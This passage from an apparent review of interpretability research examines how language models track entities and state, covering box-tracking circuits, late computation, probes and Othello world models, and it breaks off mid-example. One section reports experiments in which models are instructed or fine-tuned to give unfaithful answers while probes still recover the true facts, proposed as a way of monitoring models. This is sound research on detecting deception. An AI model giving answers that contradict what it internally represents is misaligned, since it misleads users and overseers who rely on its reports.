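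They lettered the groups backwards from the answer. Given "the peach is in Box 1" and later "Box 1 contains the", the heads work in this order:

1. Group D, at the "1" in the description, collects information about the phrase it belongs to.
2. Group C, at the "1" in the query, attends to the earlier "1" and copies this information.
3. Group B, at the final "the", reads the information from the query's "1".
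4. Group A, also at the final "the", uses it to attend to "peach" and makes that word more probable.

The groups pass the position of the right object in the text from one to the next. The model retrieves the word "peach" only at the last step, directly from where the text mentions it. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier described something similar as a binding ID, an abstract vector that a model adds to both members of a pair to mark that they belong together.

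*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "first object in the story". One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is the information the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model needs that information. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to that position.

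They tested this on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Llama-3-70B processed one story where the right answer was coffee, and another where the characters came in the opposite order, the drinks were different and the right answer was tea. The researchers then copied the activations at the last position of the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied them at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the coffee story. When they copied them after layer 56, it answered "tea". "Beer" is wrong for both stories, and it makes sense only if the middle layers carry a pointer to the drink's place in the story. The model then used the pointer from the tea story to fetch whichever drink occupied that place in the coffee story.

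Prakash, Shapira and colleagues suggest why training would produce this method. A model processes text in order, without access to what comes next, so working out the answer to every possible question would be wasteful. It is more useful to attach addresses to facts that might matter later. The model therefore labels facts as it reads them, but does most of the combining only after there is a question.

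Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B treats "Put the watch into Box 1" much like another line of the description. They traced one set of heads for objects in the description and another for objects that a PUT adds. The two sets shared many heads in Groups A and B but few in Groups C and D. Swapping the Group D heads between the sets did little damage, though, so they seem to do the same job. Both sets also stored positions in the same directions of the residual stream. When asked about Box 1, the model can therefore retrieve the peach and the watch together, without first working out what the box contained before the PUT.

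In stories with one PUT, the model's most probable first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it listed the full contents correctly only about 19% of the time. It usually gave either the objects from the description or those from the PUT, and rarely both. The tracing used only stories where the first word was right, so it shows more about how the model finds one object than about how it assembles a full answer.

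### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Retrieval by position can't explain how models handle removals. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a lookup for Box 2 would still find the jar in the description, so some other mechanism must stop the model from naming it.

Tang and colleagues first measured how CodeLlama-13B ranked an object as the next word, with and without a sentence saying that the object was removed from a box. Adding the sentence lowered the object's rank relative to the other objects when the removal was from the queried box, and lowered it less when the removal was from a different box. Several other model families showed the same effect, including some models without special training on code.

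The researchers then trained probes on the object and the box number in every phrase. For each object and box, a probe predicted whether the object had never been in the box, was in it now, or had been removed. In the early layers, the probes could predict this from either word, but they were more accurate on the box number. To find out which word affected the answer, the researchers erased the directions that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. Erasing them at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing them at the "2" of "Box 2" did not, even in many layers at once.

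They conclude that a removal works roughly as follows:

1. The model processes "Remove the jar from Box 2" and places a remove tag on the word "jar" in an early layer.
2. The query arrives, and the model gathers candidate objects from the text.
3. The tag makes the jar less probable, whichever box the query names.

A MOVE uses both mechanisms. The object gets a remove tag, and its destination's box number gets a signal like the one from a PUT, which binds the object to the new box. It is unclear how the tag influences the last position, because attempts to trace its path failed. The difference in ranking between the queried box and other boxes suggests another mechanism that does depend on the box, but Tang and colleagues think it is too weak to override the tag.

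This crude method is good enough for the original box task. Each object exists only once, so an object removed from its box is no longer anywhere in the scenario, and the model can suppress it everywhere without error.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

The difference can show up in stories where an object is removed from one box but the model should still name it in another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three such situations.

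| Situation | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't hold it | Box 0 holds a pill and Box 3 a hat. The text says to remove the hat from Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | hat |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 holds a jar and another pill. The text says to remove the pill from Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | jar, pill |
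| An object comes back after its removal | Box 0 holds an apple and Box 1 a peach. The text says to take the peach out of Box 1 and then to put it into Box 0, and asks about Box 0. | apple, peach |

A model that updated each box separately would handle these stories as well as any others, but one that relies on the remove tag should leave out the hat, the pill and the peach. The next table shows how often each model left the object out. It also shows how often the object returned to the answer in those cases when the researchers erased the tag at the single layer where erasing it worked best.

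| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: object left out | Llama-3.1-70B: object left out | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object comes back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The highest rates come from the most ambiguous situation. Someone who reads that the hat is in Box 3 and is then told to remove it from Box 0 might assume the writer got the number wrong and deliberately leave out the hat. The stories with two pills are a fairer test, because the instruction makes sense and clearly concerns only one pill. Llama-3.1-70B still left out the other pill in more than a quarter of these stories.

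Some of the omissions may be unrelated to the tag, since CodeLlama-13B often gives incomplete lists even when the text removes nothing. But erasing the tag restored the missing pill in almost three quarters of cases in both models, which is good evidence that the tag caused most of the omissions.

The stories in which an object comes back fit the account less well. Llama-3.1-70B rarely failed on them, so it must have some way to let a later PUT override an earlier removal. Its 50% repair rate means little, because only about three stories needed repair. In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag fixed only 24% of these failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to get the order of operations right, and erasing a tag can't help with that. The larger model did better in all three situations, so these rates are a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026, which the experiments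 didn't include.

Unlike correct answers, these errors help tell the two methods apart, because a model that kept a separate, up-to-date record for each box would probably not omit the second pill.

### A swap that doesn't name its objects

Every operation in these stories names the object it affects, which makes retrieval easy. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies a swap that names only the boxes, not the objects inside them. In the paper's example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model then reads an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, followed by a question about which item Box R contains.

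Oh and Demberg found signs that after the swap, the model leaves the original pairs as they are and redirects the search when the question comes, rather than recording that Box R now holds the sock and Box S the rabbit. When asked about Box R, the model goes to the position of Box S's original contents and retrieves "sock" from there. In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads picked the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

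They also compared two places where the model might store the updated arrangement. Replacing the activations at the full stop after the swap with those from a story with a different arrangement shifted the answer for only one box. Replacing them at the colon where the model gives its answer had a stronger effect and shifted the answer for all three boxes. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model has some information about the swap before the question, but works out its consequences mainly when it retrieves the answer.

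The experiments covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and details of the circuit differed between the Gemma and Llama families. Most of the stories contained a single swap, which is the easiest case for retrieval on demand because the model needs only one redirection. With a long series of swaps, the model would have to follow a chain of redirections after the question, so keeping a running record would save much more work.

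### Mental arithmetic at the last position

A model doing arithmetic could also either work ahead or wait. Someone who reads "42 + 20 − 15 =" from left to right can work out 62 on reaching the 20, then subtract 15. A transformer could likewise store 62 at the position of the 20. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models need such intermediate results when they answer without writing out any reasoning.

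They developed two techniques. Context-aware mean ablation prevents a position from using what came before it in the early layers. It replaces the activation at position $t$ after a chosen number of layers, $L_{\text{wait}}$, with an average:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L_{\text{wait}})}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P(x\mid x_t)}\left[m(x',t,L_{\text{wait}})\right]$$

Here $m(x',t,L_{\text{wait}})$ is the model's activation at that position for a problem $x'$, and the average covers problems of the same form with the same token at position $t$. For the 20 in the example, these are problems such as "7 + 20 − 3" and "81 + 20 − 46". The average preserves the information that this is a 20 in the middle of a sum, but it can't contain 62, because the first number varies.

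The other technique, attention-based peeking, restricts which positions a token can attend to in chosen layers. Mamidanna and colleagues used it to stop the numbers and signs from exchanging information, while the last position could still collect information from all of them for a few layers. After that, the last position had to finish alone. (Every token could still attend to the marker that opens the text, because the models fail without it.)

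For sums of three numbers, the researchers applied the averaging to the first 15 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, let the last position collect information in the next two, and isolated that position for the remaining 15. This stripped-down model could add the first two numbers only at the last position, yet it correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right.

On its own, this shows only that the model *can* manage without intermediate results at earlier positions. The full model might also compute 62 at the position of the 20. But the researchers then left everything else intact and blocked the last position from attending to the numbers in just one of the two transfer layers (the sixteenth of 32). Performance fell sharply on every arithmetic task they tried, so the ordinary model seems to depend on the same late transfer.

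The result covers only numbers from 0 to 100 that are each a single token. The method worked for most combinations of addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but less well in the older models Pythia and GPT-J. On problems with two numbers, the stripped-down versions of those older models kept 44% to 79% of the correct answers. The method also worked on problems phrased as "The sum of A and B is".

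The method failed almost completely on short stories and Python code. In one story, John has some cookies and gives some to Jane, and the model must say how many he has left. Llama-3-8B answered over 99% of such problems correctly, but the stripped-down version retained only 2% of those correct answers. This problem is the closest in the paper to entity tracking, and it seems to need some exchange of information that the restrictions block. That exchange may only connect John with his cookies and establish what "gave" does to their number, so the result doesn't show that the model subtracts before it reaches the end. But the evidence for late computation comes from bare arithmetic, and extending it to described situations would require further tests.

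### Models that do combine changes across layers

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a different pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia models trained to output the final order of three or five objects after a series of moves that rearrange them. They trained models of various sizes, some from scratch and some after ordinary pretraining. The training data came from a million sequences of 100 moves.

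A model could apply the moves one by one. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of this, and no evidence that the models combined all the moves in a single step either. Some models seemed to use what the paper calls an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring groups of moves in successive layers. If $a_t$ is the move at position $t$, the activation after layer $l$ represents the combined effect of the last $2^l$ moves:

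$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

After eight moves, $a_0$ to $a_7$, the last position would contain the following:

| Layer | Moves combined at the last position |
|---|---|
| 0 | $a_7$ |
| 1 | $a_6a_7$ |
| 2 | $a_4a_5a_6a_7$ |
| 3 | $a_0a_1a_2a_3a_4a_5a_6a_7$ |

This works because grouping doesn't affect the result. Combining $a_4$ with $a_5$, then $a_6$ with $a_7$, and then combining the two results gives the same rearrangement as making the four moves in turn. The number of moves covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

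Other models first ruled out half of the possible orders. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and for a given rearrangement the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. With three objects, an even number of swaps can reach only three of the six possible orders. These models worked out in the early layers whether the number was even or odd, then found the right order among the remaining ones with a method like the associative algorithm.

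The evidence comes from probes and causal interventions. Probes could decode the final order of longer sequences at deeper layers, and the maximum length grew roughly exponentially with depth, as both algorithms predict. When the researchers copied activations from one sequence into another, the early positions stopped mattering after the first layers, and later positions stopped mattering at progressively higher layers. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a model using one of these algorithms must show the patterns it predicts, but that showing them doesn't prove the model uses that algorithm.

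These models combine changes in stages. Tang and colleagues failed to find this when models read the box stories, and they suspect that the difference lies in the text. The box stories name the objects that a model must report, and each operation mentions the objects it affects, so the model can retrieve them directly. In a series of abstract rearrangements, no single move reveals the final order, so the model has nothing to retrieve.

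Oh and Demberg's results complicate this explanation. Their swap doesn't mention the rabbit or the sock, and the models still did most of the computation at retrieval. The explanation could still hold if it matters only that the objects appear somewhere in the text, or if one swap is too few to make a running record worthwhile.

The training may matter just as much. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to output the order of the objects after *every* move, so the models were in effect queried at each step and needed the current order ready. In a box story, the model gets no question until the end, and then a question about only one box. On this reading, the permutation models also work out what they are asked for, and they keep an up-to-date state because their training required it after every move. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same algorithms for situations described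 in ordinary language. Training a model on the same rearrangements but scoring it only on the final position of one object would help separate the two explanations.

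## The case that models represent more than they are asked

Tang and colleagues could decode little beyond the contents of the queried box at the end of a box story, even in Llama-3.1-70B. Other researchers have decoded much more about a described situation by looking at other positions in the text or studying other kinds of models. Their results suggest that some facts are available inside a model before anyone asks about them. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the model had already worked out the facts or the probe prompted it to.

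### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) investigated whether language models that learn only from text represent the situation a text describes in addition to its wording. Their paper, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, two models from around 2020.

The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue two sets of texts. Those in Alchemy list the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The others came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games in which a player might open a door or take a key from a chest. In Alchemy, no question names a particular beaker, but the contents of any beaker can affect what comes next, because nobody can pour from an empty one.

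They then trained linear probes to predict the final state of each entity. For a beaker, the probe used the average activation over the words that first describe it. The table shows the percentage of entities, and of whole situations, for which every fact was right.

| Method | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, all beakers | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
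| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The probes did better than either guess, so the activations contained some information about the changes. The gain for single beakers is modest, though. About 63% of beakers end up as they began, so a probe that was right about all of those would need to get only a third of the changed ones right to reach 75.5%. General pretraining seems to matter more than fine-tuning. The probe was right about 74.1% of beakers with a T5 model that had not been fine-tuned, but 62.8% with a model trained only on the Alchemy texts.

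Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether this information affects what the models write. They took two texts with the same opening description, then ended one with an instruction that empties the first beaker and the other with an instruction that empties the second. They then replaced the first text's activations at the description of the second beaker with the matching activations from the second text. No real text had produced this combination, but it should represent both beakers as empty. T5 then wrote an instruction that made sense with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original texts. For BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

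These results don't carry over directly to today's chat models. BART and T5 have an encoder that processes the whole input without a causal mask. In Alchemy, the probes worked best at the words of the opening description, especially the colour. The activations at "green" in "the first beaker has 2 green" could therefore reflect an instruction, several sentences later, to drain the beaker. A model with a causal mask would have to store the new contents at a later position or compute them when needed.

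Models' outputs also provide some evidence against this case. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes tests that used models' predictions rather than probes. The results suggested that models reading simple procedures either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it.

### Arithmetic with quantities the answer doesn't need

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a model that does read from left to right. The model was a version of GPT-2, a small transformer with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems with worked solutions, so it couldn't have learned anything from other text.

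Each problem defines a set of quantities in random order. Some sentences give a number, such as "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13". Others define a quantity as a sum, difference or multiple of other quantities. A question then asks for one of them. Arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22, and 17 + 13 = 7. The solutions compute only what the answer requires. In one example, the question is how many backpacks Central High has, and the solution skips the numbers of film studios and dance studios at Riverview High.

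The model solved about 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on, and its correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. It did less well when the researchers changed the question in a finished problem, which made the problem unlike those in training. Even then, it averaged fewer than 0.7 unnecessary operations per correct solution.

To write such short solutions, the model must have some way to tell which quantities matter. The researchers probed for six properties, which a small example of theirs helps to illustrate:

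- X = 3 + 2
- E = 3 + X
- Y = X + 2
- What is Y?

The shortest solution computes X = 5 and then Y = 7, without computing E. The table shows the correct value of each property just after the solution computes X.

| Property | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| The answer requires the quantity | true for X and Y, false for E |
| One quantity depends on another, directly or through others | E depends on X, and Y depends on X |
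| The solution has already computed the quantity | true for X, false for E and Y |
| The quantity's value, or "not computed" | 5 for X, "not computed" for E and Y |
| The solution could compute the quantity next | true for E and Y |
| The solution could compute it next, and the answer requires it | true for Y, false for E |

The probes were highly accurate for all six properties on problems like those in training. The probe for whether the answer requires a quantity also helped explain the model's mistakes. In 51% to 83% of cases where the model included an unnecessary quantity in an otherwise correct solution, depending on the test set, this probe had labelled the quantity as necessary before the solution began.

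The most surprising result is how accurately probes identified dependencies at the end of the problem, before the question. Their accuracy was between 98.5% and 99.7% even for quantities that the answer doesn't need. If the model prepared only what the answer needs, one would expect high accuracy on what Y depends on and low accuracy on what E depends on. Most pairs of quantities are unrelated, so always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time, but accuracy was high for pairs with a dependency as well as for pairs without one.

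The researchers also trained models on problems that began with the question. Such a model can tell which quantities matter as it reads the problem, and could ignore the rest. The probes were still 97.8% to 99.7% accurate for dependencies of unneeded quantities.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model works out the dependencies between all pairs of quantities before it receives any question, although the training solutions never require this. They say people usually start from the question and work backwards. They repeated the claim that models compute "all-pair dependencies" and humans don't when they presented *Physics of Language Models* at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

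### Knowing a dependency without knowing a value

Even if this conclusion is right, it concerns only how the quantities relate to each other. In the example, a model could represent that E depends on X, and so have what it needs to plan a calculation of E, without having worked out that E is 8.

The probes for values can't show whether the model also computes the values of quantities it doesn't need. The experiment labels any quantity that the written solution hasn't computed as "not computed", so if the model had silently worked out that E is 8, a probe that detected this would have counted as wrong.

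This matters for comparing the result with the box task, because the contents of a box are more like a value than a dependency. A model could represent that a transfer from Box 0 affects Box 1 but not compute the resulting contents until someone asks.

### Are the extra dependencies really unnecessary?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the claim that the model learned something its training didn't call for. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), he points out that the model was trained to predict the next token, not to solve problems, and that the dependencies probably help it predict tokens.

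The way the problems are written supports him. The training texts include the problems as well as the solutions, so the model learns to predict the sentences that define quantities. These definitions are never circular. If a problem has already defined E and Y in terms of X, the sentence that defines X can't mention either. A model that represents the dependencies can rule out those continuations. This could also explain why the dependencies of unneeded quantities can still be decoded when the question comes first, since they help predict the rest of the problem even if they don't help solve it.

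Computing the dependencies of E is also useful when the question comes last, because the question could be about E. Those dependencies don't help if it turns out to be about Y, but the model was trained on a range of questions, including some that required them.

Davis accepts that the model produces the shortest solutions and finds this interesting, but he thinks we can learn almost nothing about large language models from the experiment. The sentences are close to gibberish, nearly all of them follow one pattern, and arithmetic modulo 23 has no connection to counting real objects. These are good reasons not to generalize to how chat models solve ordinary word problems. They are weaker reasons to doubt the narrower claim that a left-to-right transformer *can* represent relations that the current question doesn't require. Davis allows that a large language model might be able to do whatever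 this system does.

### The probe as a question

Davis did not examine the probing method. Another objection to it, which Ye and colleagues don't discuss, is that the probe itself may act as a query.

To test whether the model represents that E depends on X, the researchers cut the text at the end of the problem, add the names of E and X between special markers, and run the model. A linear classifier then predicts whether the dependency holds, using the last layer's activations at the final marker. The researchers train the classifier for 100,000 steps together with a small adjustment to the model's input vectors, keeping the model's parameters otherwise fixed.

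The model therefore processes the two names after the problem and could work out the dependency then, as it might with a box named in a query. In that case, high accuracy would show that the model can determine any dependency when someone names the quantities, but not that it had done so beforehand.

The model's training makes this a serious possibility. Whether E depends on X is the same question as whether X is necessary when the problem asks for E. The model was trained to determine this, because the question could name many different quantities and the solution had to include everything the named quantity depended on. A model that did nothing until the question came would have learned to work out dependencies for whichever quantity was named after the problem, and the probe names one there.

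The main control doesn't exclude this explanation. The researchers applied the same method to a network with random parameters and got much lower accuracy. This shows that the classifier and the small adjustment can't learn the task without the trained model. But an untrained network would fail whether the trained model works out the dependencies before or after the names appear, so the comparison can't distinguish these two possibilities.

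Another of the paper's results may favour the later computation, though it isn't decisive either. In a 20-layer version of the model, early layers were good at identifying necessary quantities close to the one in the question, while those several steps away required deeper layers. Ye and colleagues interpret this as reasoning that works outwards from the question, layer by layer. If the model had already worked out the dependencies between all pairs before the question, a quick lookup might be enough, and distance would matter less. But the model might also build up longer chains of dependencies in deeper layers as it processes the problem, and it could retrieve them for the question only once they were complete.

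A stricter test would give the names to the classifier but not to the model. Li, Nye and Andreas did something similar with the beakers, encoding each statement, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", separately from the story. The model never processed the two together, so the statement couldn't prompt it to work anything out. The arithmetic experiment shows that a small model can determine, without writing out any reasoning, dependencies that the answer doesn't need. Without the stricter test, we don't know whether it does so before anyone mentions the quantities.

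A follow-up on larger models doesn't settle this. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with ordinary pretraining. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Here the points are statements, and the arrows show which statements support which. In the main experiments, the model receives a list of facts and rules followed by a single statement. Probes at that statement predict how it fits into the proof of an answer.

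The added statement could prompt the computation here too. In one control, Zhong and colleagues left out the facts and rules, and the probes did much worse. The drop shows that the model relates the statement to its context, but it could do that before or after reaching the statement. The researchers also probed the places where the model mentioned a statement in its own written reasoning. That avoids adding text, but by then the model has read the question and is already working on the answer. Because the graphs contain only the steps that lead to the answer, the experiments don't test whether the model represents anything the answer doesn't need.

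### Reading facts from a passage without a question

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed a method that avoids this problem by reading facts from the activations over a passage, without adding a question or the name of anything the passage mentions. They used Tulu-2-13b, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters. Each passage gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, six facts in total.

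The method combines two kinds of measurement. One uses a separate probe for names, countries, occupations and foods. At every token, the probe for countries compares the activation $Z$ with a vector $u^{(i)}$ for each country $i$ on its list:

$$P(Z)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_i\, u^{(i)}\cdot Z & \text{if } \max_i\, u^{(i)}\cdot Z>h\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It picks the country that matches best, unless even the best match falls below a threshold $h$.

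The other measurement determines who goes with what. It relies on a binding subspace, a small set of directions in which the activations for a name and its attribute resemble each other. The researchers found 50 such directions among the model's 5,120. They measure how strongly two activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ belong together with

$$d(Z_s,Z_t)=Z_s^{\top}US^2U^{\top}Z_t$$

where $U$ contains the 50 directions and $S$ gives each one a weight.

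For the passage "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy", the method works as follows:

1. The name probe finds Greg and Laura, and the country probe finds Peru and Italy.
2. For Peru, the method calculates $d$ with Greg and with Laura, and picks the name with the higher value.
3. It does the same for Italy.
4. If all goes well, it reports that Greg lives in Peru and Laura in Italy.

To find the subspace, the researchers used prompts that asked where a person lives, and looked for changes to a name and a country that together had the largest effect on the answer. They could then apply the subspace to a passage without asking anything. When they swapped the part of the activations in this subspace between two names, the model swapped the two people's countries, which showed that the subspace affects the model's answers.

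### Stories, Spanish and misleading answers

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on passages made from a simple English template. They tested the probes on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo had written from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the probed model about each fact directly.

The researchers scored the results with the Jaccard index, the number of correct facts reported divided by the number of distinct facts in either the report or the passage. A method that finds every word but gives half of the attributes to the wrong person reports three correct facts and three false ones, and misses three of the passage's six facts, so it scores 3/9, or 0.33. The researchers got this score on the template passages when they replaced the binding subspace with random directions. The table gives the Jaccard index, followed by the percentage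 of passages with all six facts right.

| Passage | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 (100%) | 0.99 (97%) |
| Story | 0.98 (93%) | 0.90 (55%) |
| Spanish story | 0.78 (40%) | 0.78 (26%) |
| Template, after an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 (7%) | 0.99 (98%) |
| Story, after the same instruction | 0.48 (4%) | 0.90 (55%) |
| Spanish story, after the same instruction | 0.51 (6%) | 0.76 (24%) |
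| Spanish story, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 (0%) | 0.68 (9%) |

The probes transferred fairly well, although they often got at least one fact in a story wrong. The researchers used some stories and translations to set the thresholds, so the transfer isn't from templates alone.

The lower half of the table shows two attempts to make the model's answers unfaithful to the passage. In the first, the prompt begins with "Always answer the opposite." Because this instruction comes before the passage, it could have changed the activations over every fact. It changed the answers substantially but had almost no effect on the probes' results. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then contained no correct facts, but the probes still recovered most of the facts in the texts.

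A third test concerned gender bias. In one example, a passage says that a nurse lives in Singapore and later that the person living in Singapore is male. No single sentence says that the nurse is male, so this test goes slightly beyond the others. The researchers checked whether the model linked the nurse to "male" or "female". Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the facts went against a stereotype, but the probes' accuracy fell much less. Feng and colleagues infer that bias influences both how the model links the facts and how it answers questions about them.

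These results are good evidence that a model links people to their attributes before anyone asks about them, and they led Feng and colleagues to suggest using such probes to monitor models. But the facts are very simple. The probes can only output items from fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, so they can't detect anything else, such as that Greg is allergic to nuts. We would also expect the activations at the word "Peru" to encode Peru, so the pairing of a person with a country is the more informative part of the result.

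The method paired people with the right countries when a sentence listed both people and then both countries, so it doesn't simply match each country with the nearest name. But when passages introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random pairing. With three people, the measure $d$ didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

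Most importantly, nothing in the passages changes. The retrieval account of the box task predicts that a model will link Greg to Peru while reading, so the two sets of results are compatible. They would conflict if the probes could also recover the consequences of a change. Suppose the passage then said that Greg and Laura swap homes. No sentence would state that Greg now lives in Italy, so the model would have to infer it. If the probes paired Greg with Italy before any question, that would be strong evidence that the model updates facts no one has asked about. Feng and colleagues mention that future probes would need to cover changes of state.

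## Othello as a test: the whole board or only the legal moves

In the board game Othello, unlike in the passages about Greg and Laura, every move changes the situation. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The record of a game lists only the moves, so it mentions each new disc's tile only once, even if the disc later changes colour several times.

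Earlier researchers had trained language models on chess moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose Othello because its rules are simpler but it still has far too many possible games for a model to memorize. A short program can work out the true board after any list of moves, so researchers can compare the model's activations with the true board at every step. The model is also trained only to predict a legal next move, not to report the whole board. Other researchers reused the games and the trained model, which made their results easy to compare.

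### Decoding and editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input contained only the names of tiles, with no board or rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a second model trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%. Nonlinear probes for whether each tile was black, white or empty misclassified about 1.7% of tiles at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%.

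In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when tiles were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. To edit a tile, they added the probe's vector for its new state to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it.

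A model doesn't necessarily use a board that can be decoded from it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) decoded the board from a one-layer model, but editing the board inside the model showed that the model didn't use it to choose moves. A four-layer model did use the board to choose moves.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including T5, Llama-2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, though error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. They then looked for a linear mapping to align one model's activations with another's, and found similarities of 69% to 97%.

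They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. But it compares the models with each other, not with the board, and two models that encoded only the legal moves might match just as well. The comparison also used versions trained on only 20,000 games. The best match, 97%, was between BART and Mistral, although these versions chose an illegal move in about a third of positions from random games.

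### Could the legal moves account for the board?

Li, Cao and Cheung avoided Othello in their study of planning because the legal moves reveal most of the board. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a blog post about OthelloGPT, uses this fact to raise an objection to the probes and the edits. Any system that can tell which moves are legal must contain enough information to partly reconstruct the board. A probe might only be doing this reconstruction, in which case its success adds little to the fact that the model plays legally. An edit might likewise only replace one set of legal moves with another, in which case we would expect the model to predict the new set.

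The objection depends on how much of the board the legal moves determine, and they don't determine all of it. Imagine Othello on a single row of six tiles, with Black to move:

| Board | a | b | c | d | e | f | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | white | black | black | black | (empty) | a |
| 2 | (empty) | white | black | white | black | (empty) | a |

On both boards, Black can play only at a, which traps the white disc at b. The disc at d doesn't affect this, so a model that kept only the information needed to predict a legal move could discard that disc's colour.

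### Testing a model by how it generalizes

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this kind of forgetting without reading any activations. Their method, the inductive bias probe, is a fine-tuning procedure rather than a classifier. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when its examples allow many. If a model relies on the board, it should generalize in the same way from any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. For Othello, the procedure is as follows:

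1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all lists of moves leading to that board share the label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat this with new random labels, for 100 data sets in all.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after moves $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label that the model predicts after fine-tuning on data set $D$. The first measure, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two lists get the same prediction if they lead to the same board:

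$$\text{R-IB}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\}\,\middle|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\right]$$

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state is the probability that they get different predictions if they lead to different boards:

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\}\,\middle|\,\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right]$$

Both average over data sets and pairs of lists. Suppose lists 1 and 2 lead to the same board, list 3 leads to another, and four fine-tuned copies predict these labels:

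| Data set | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

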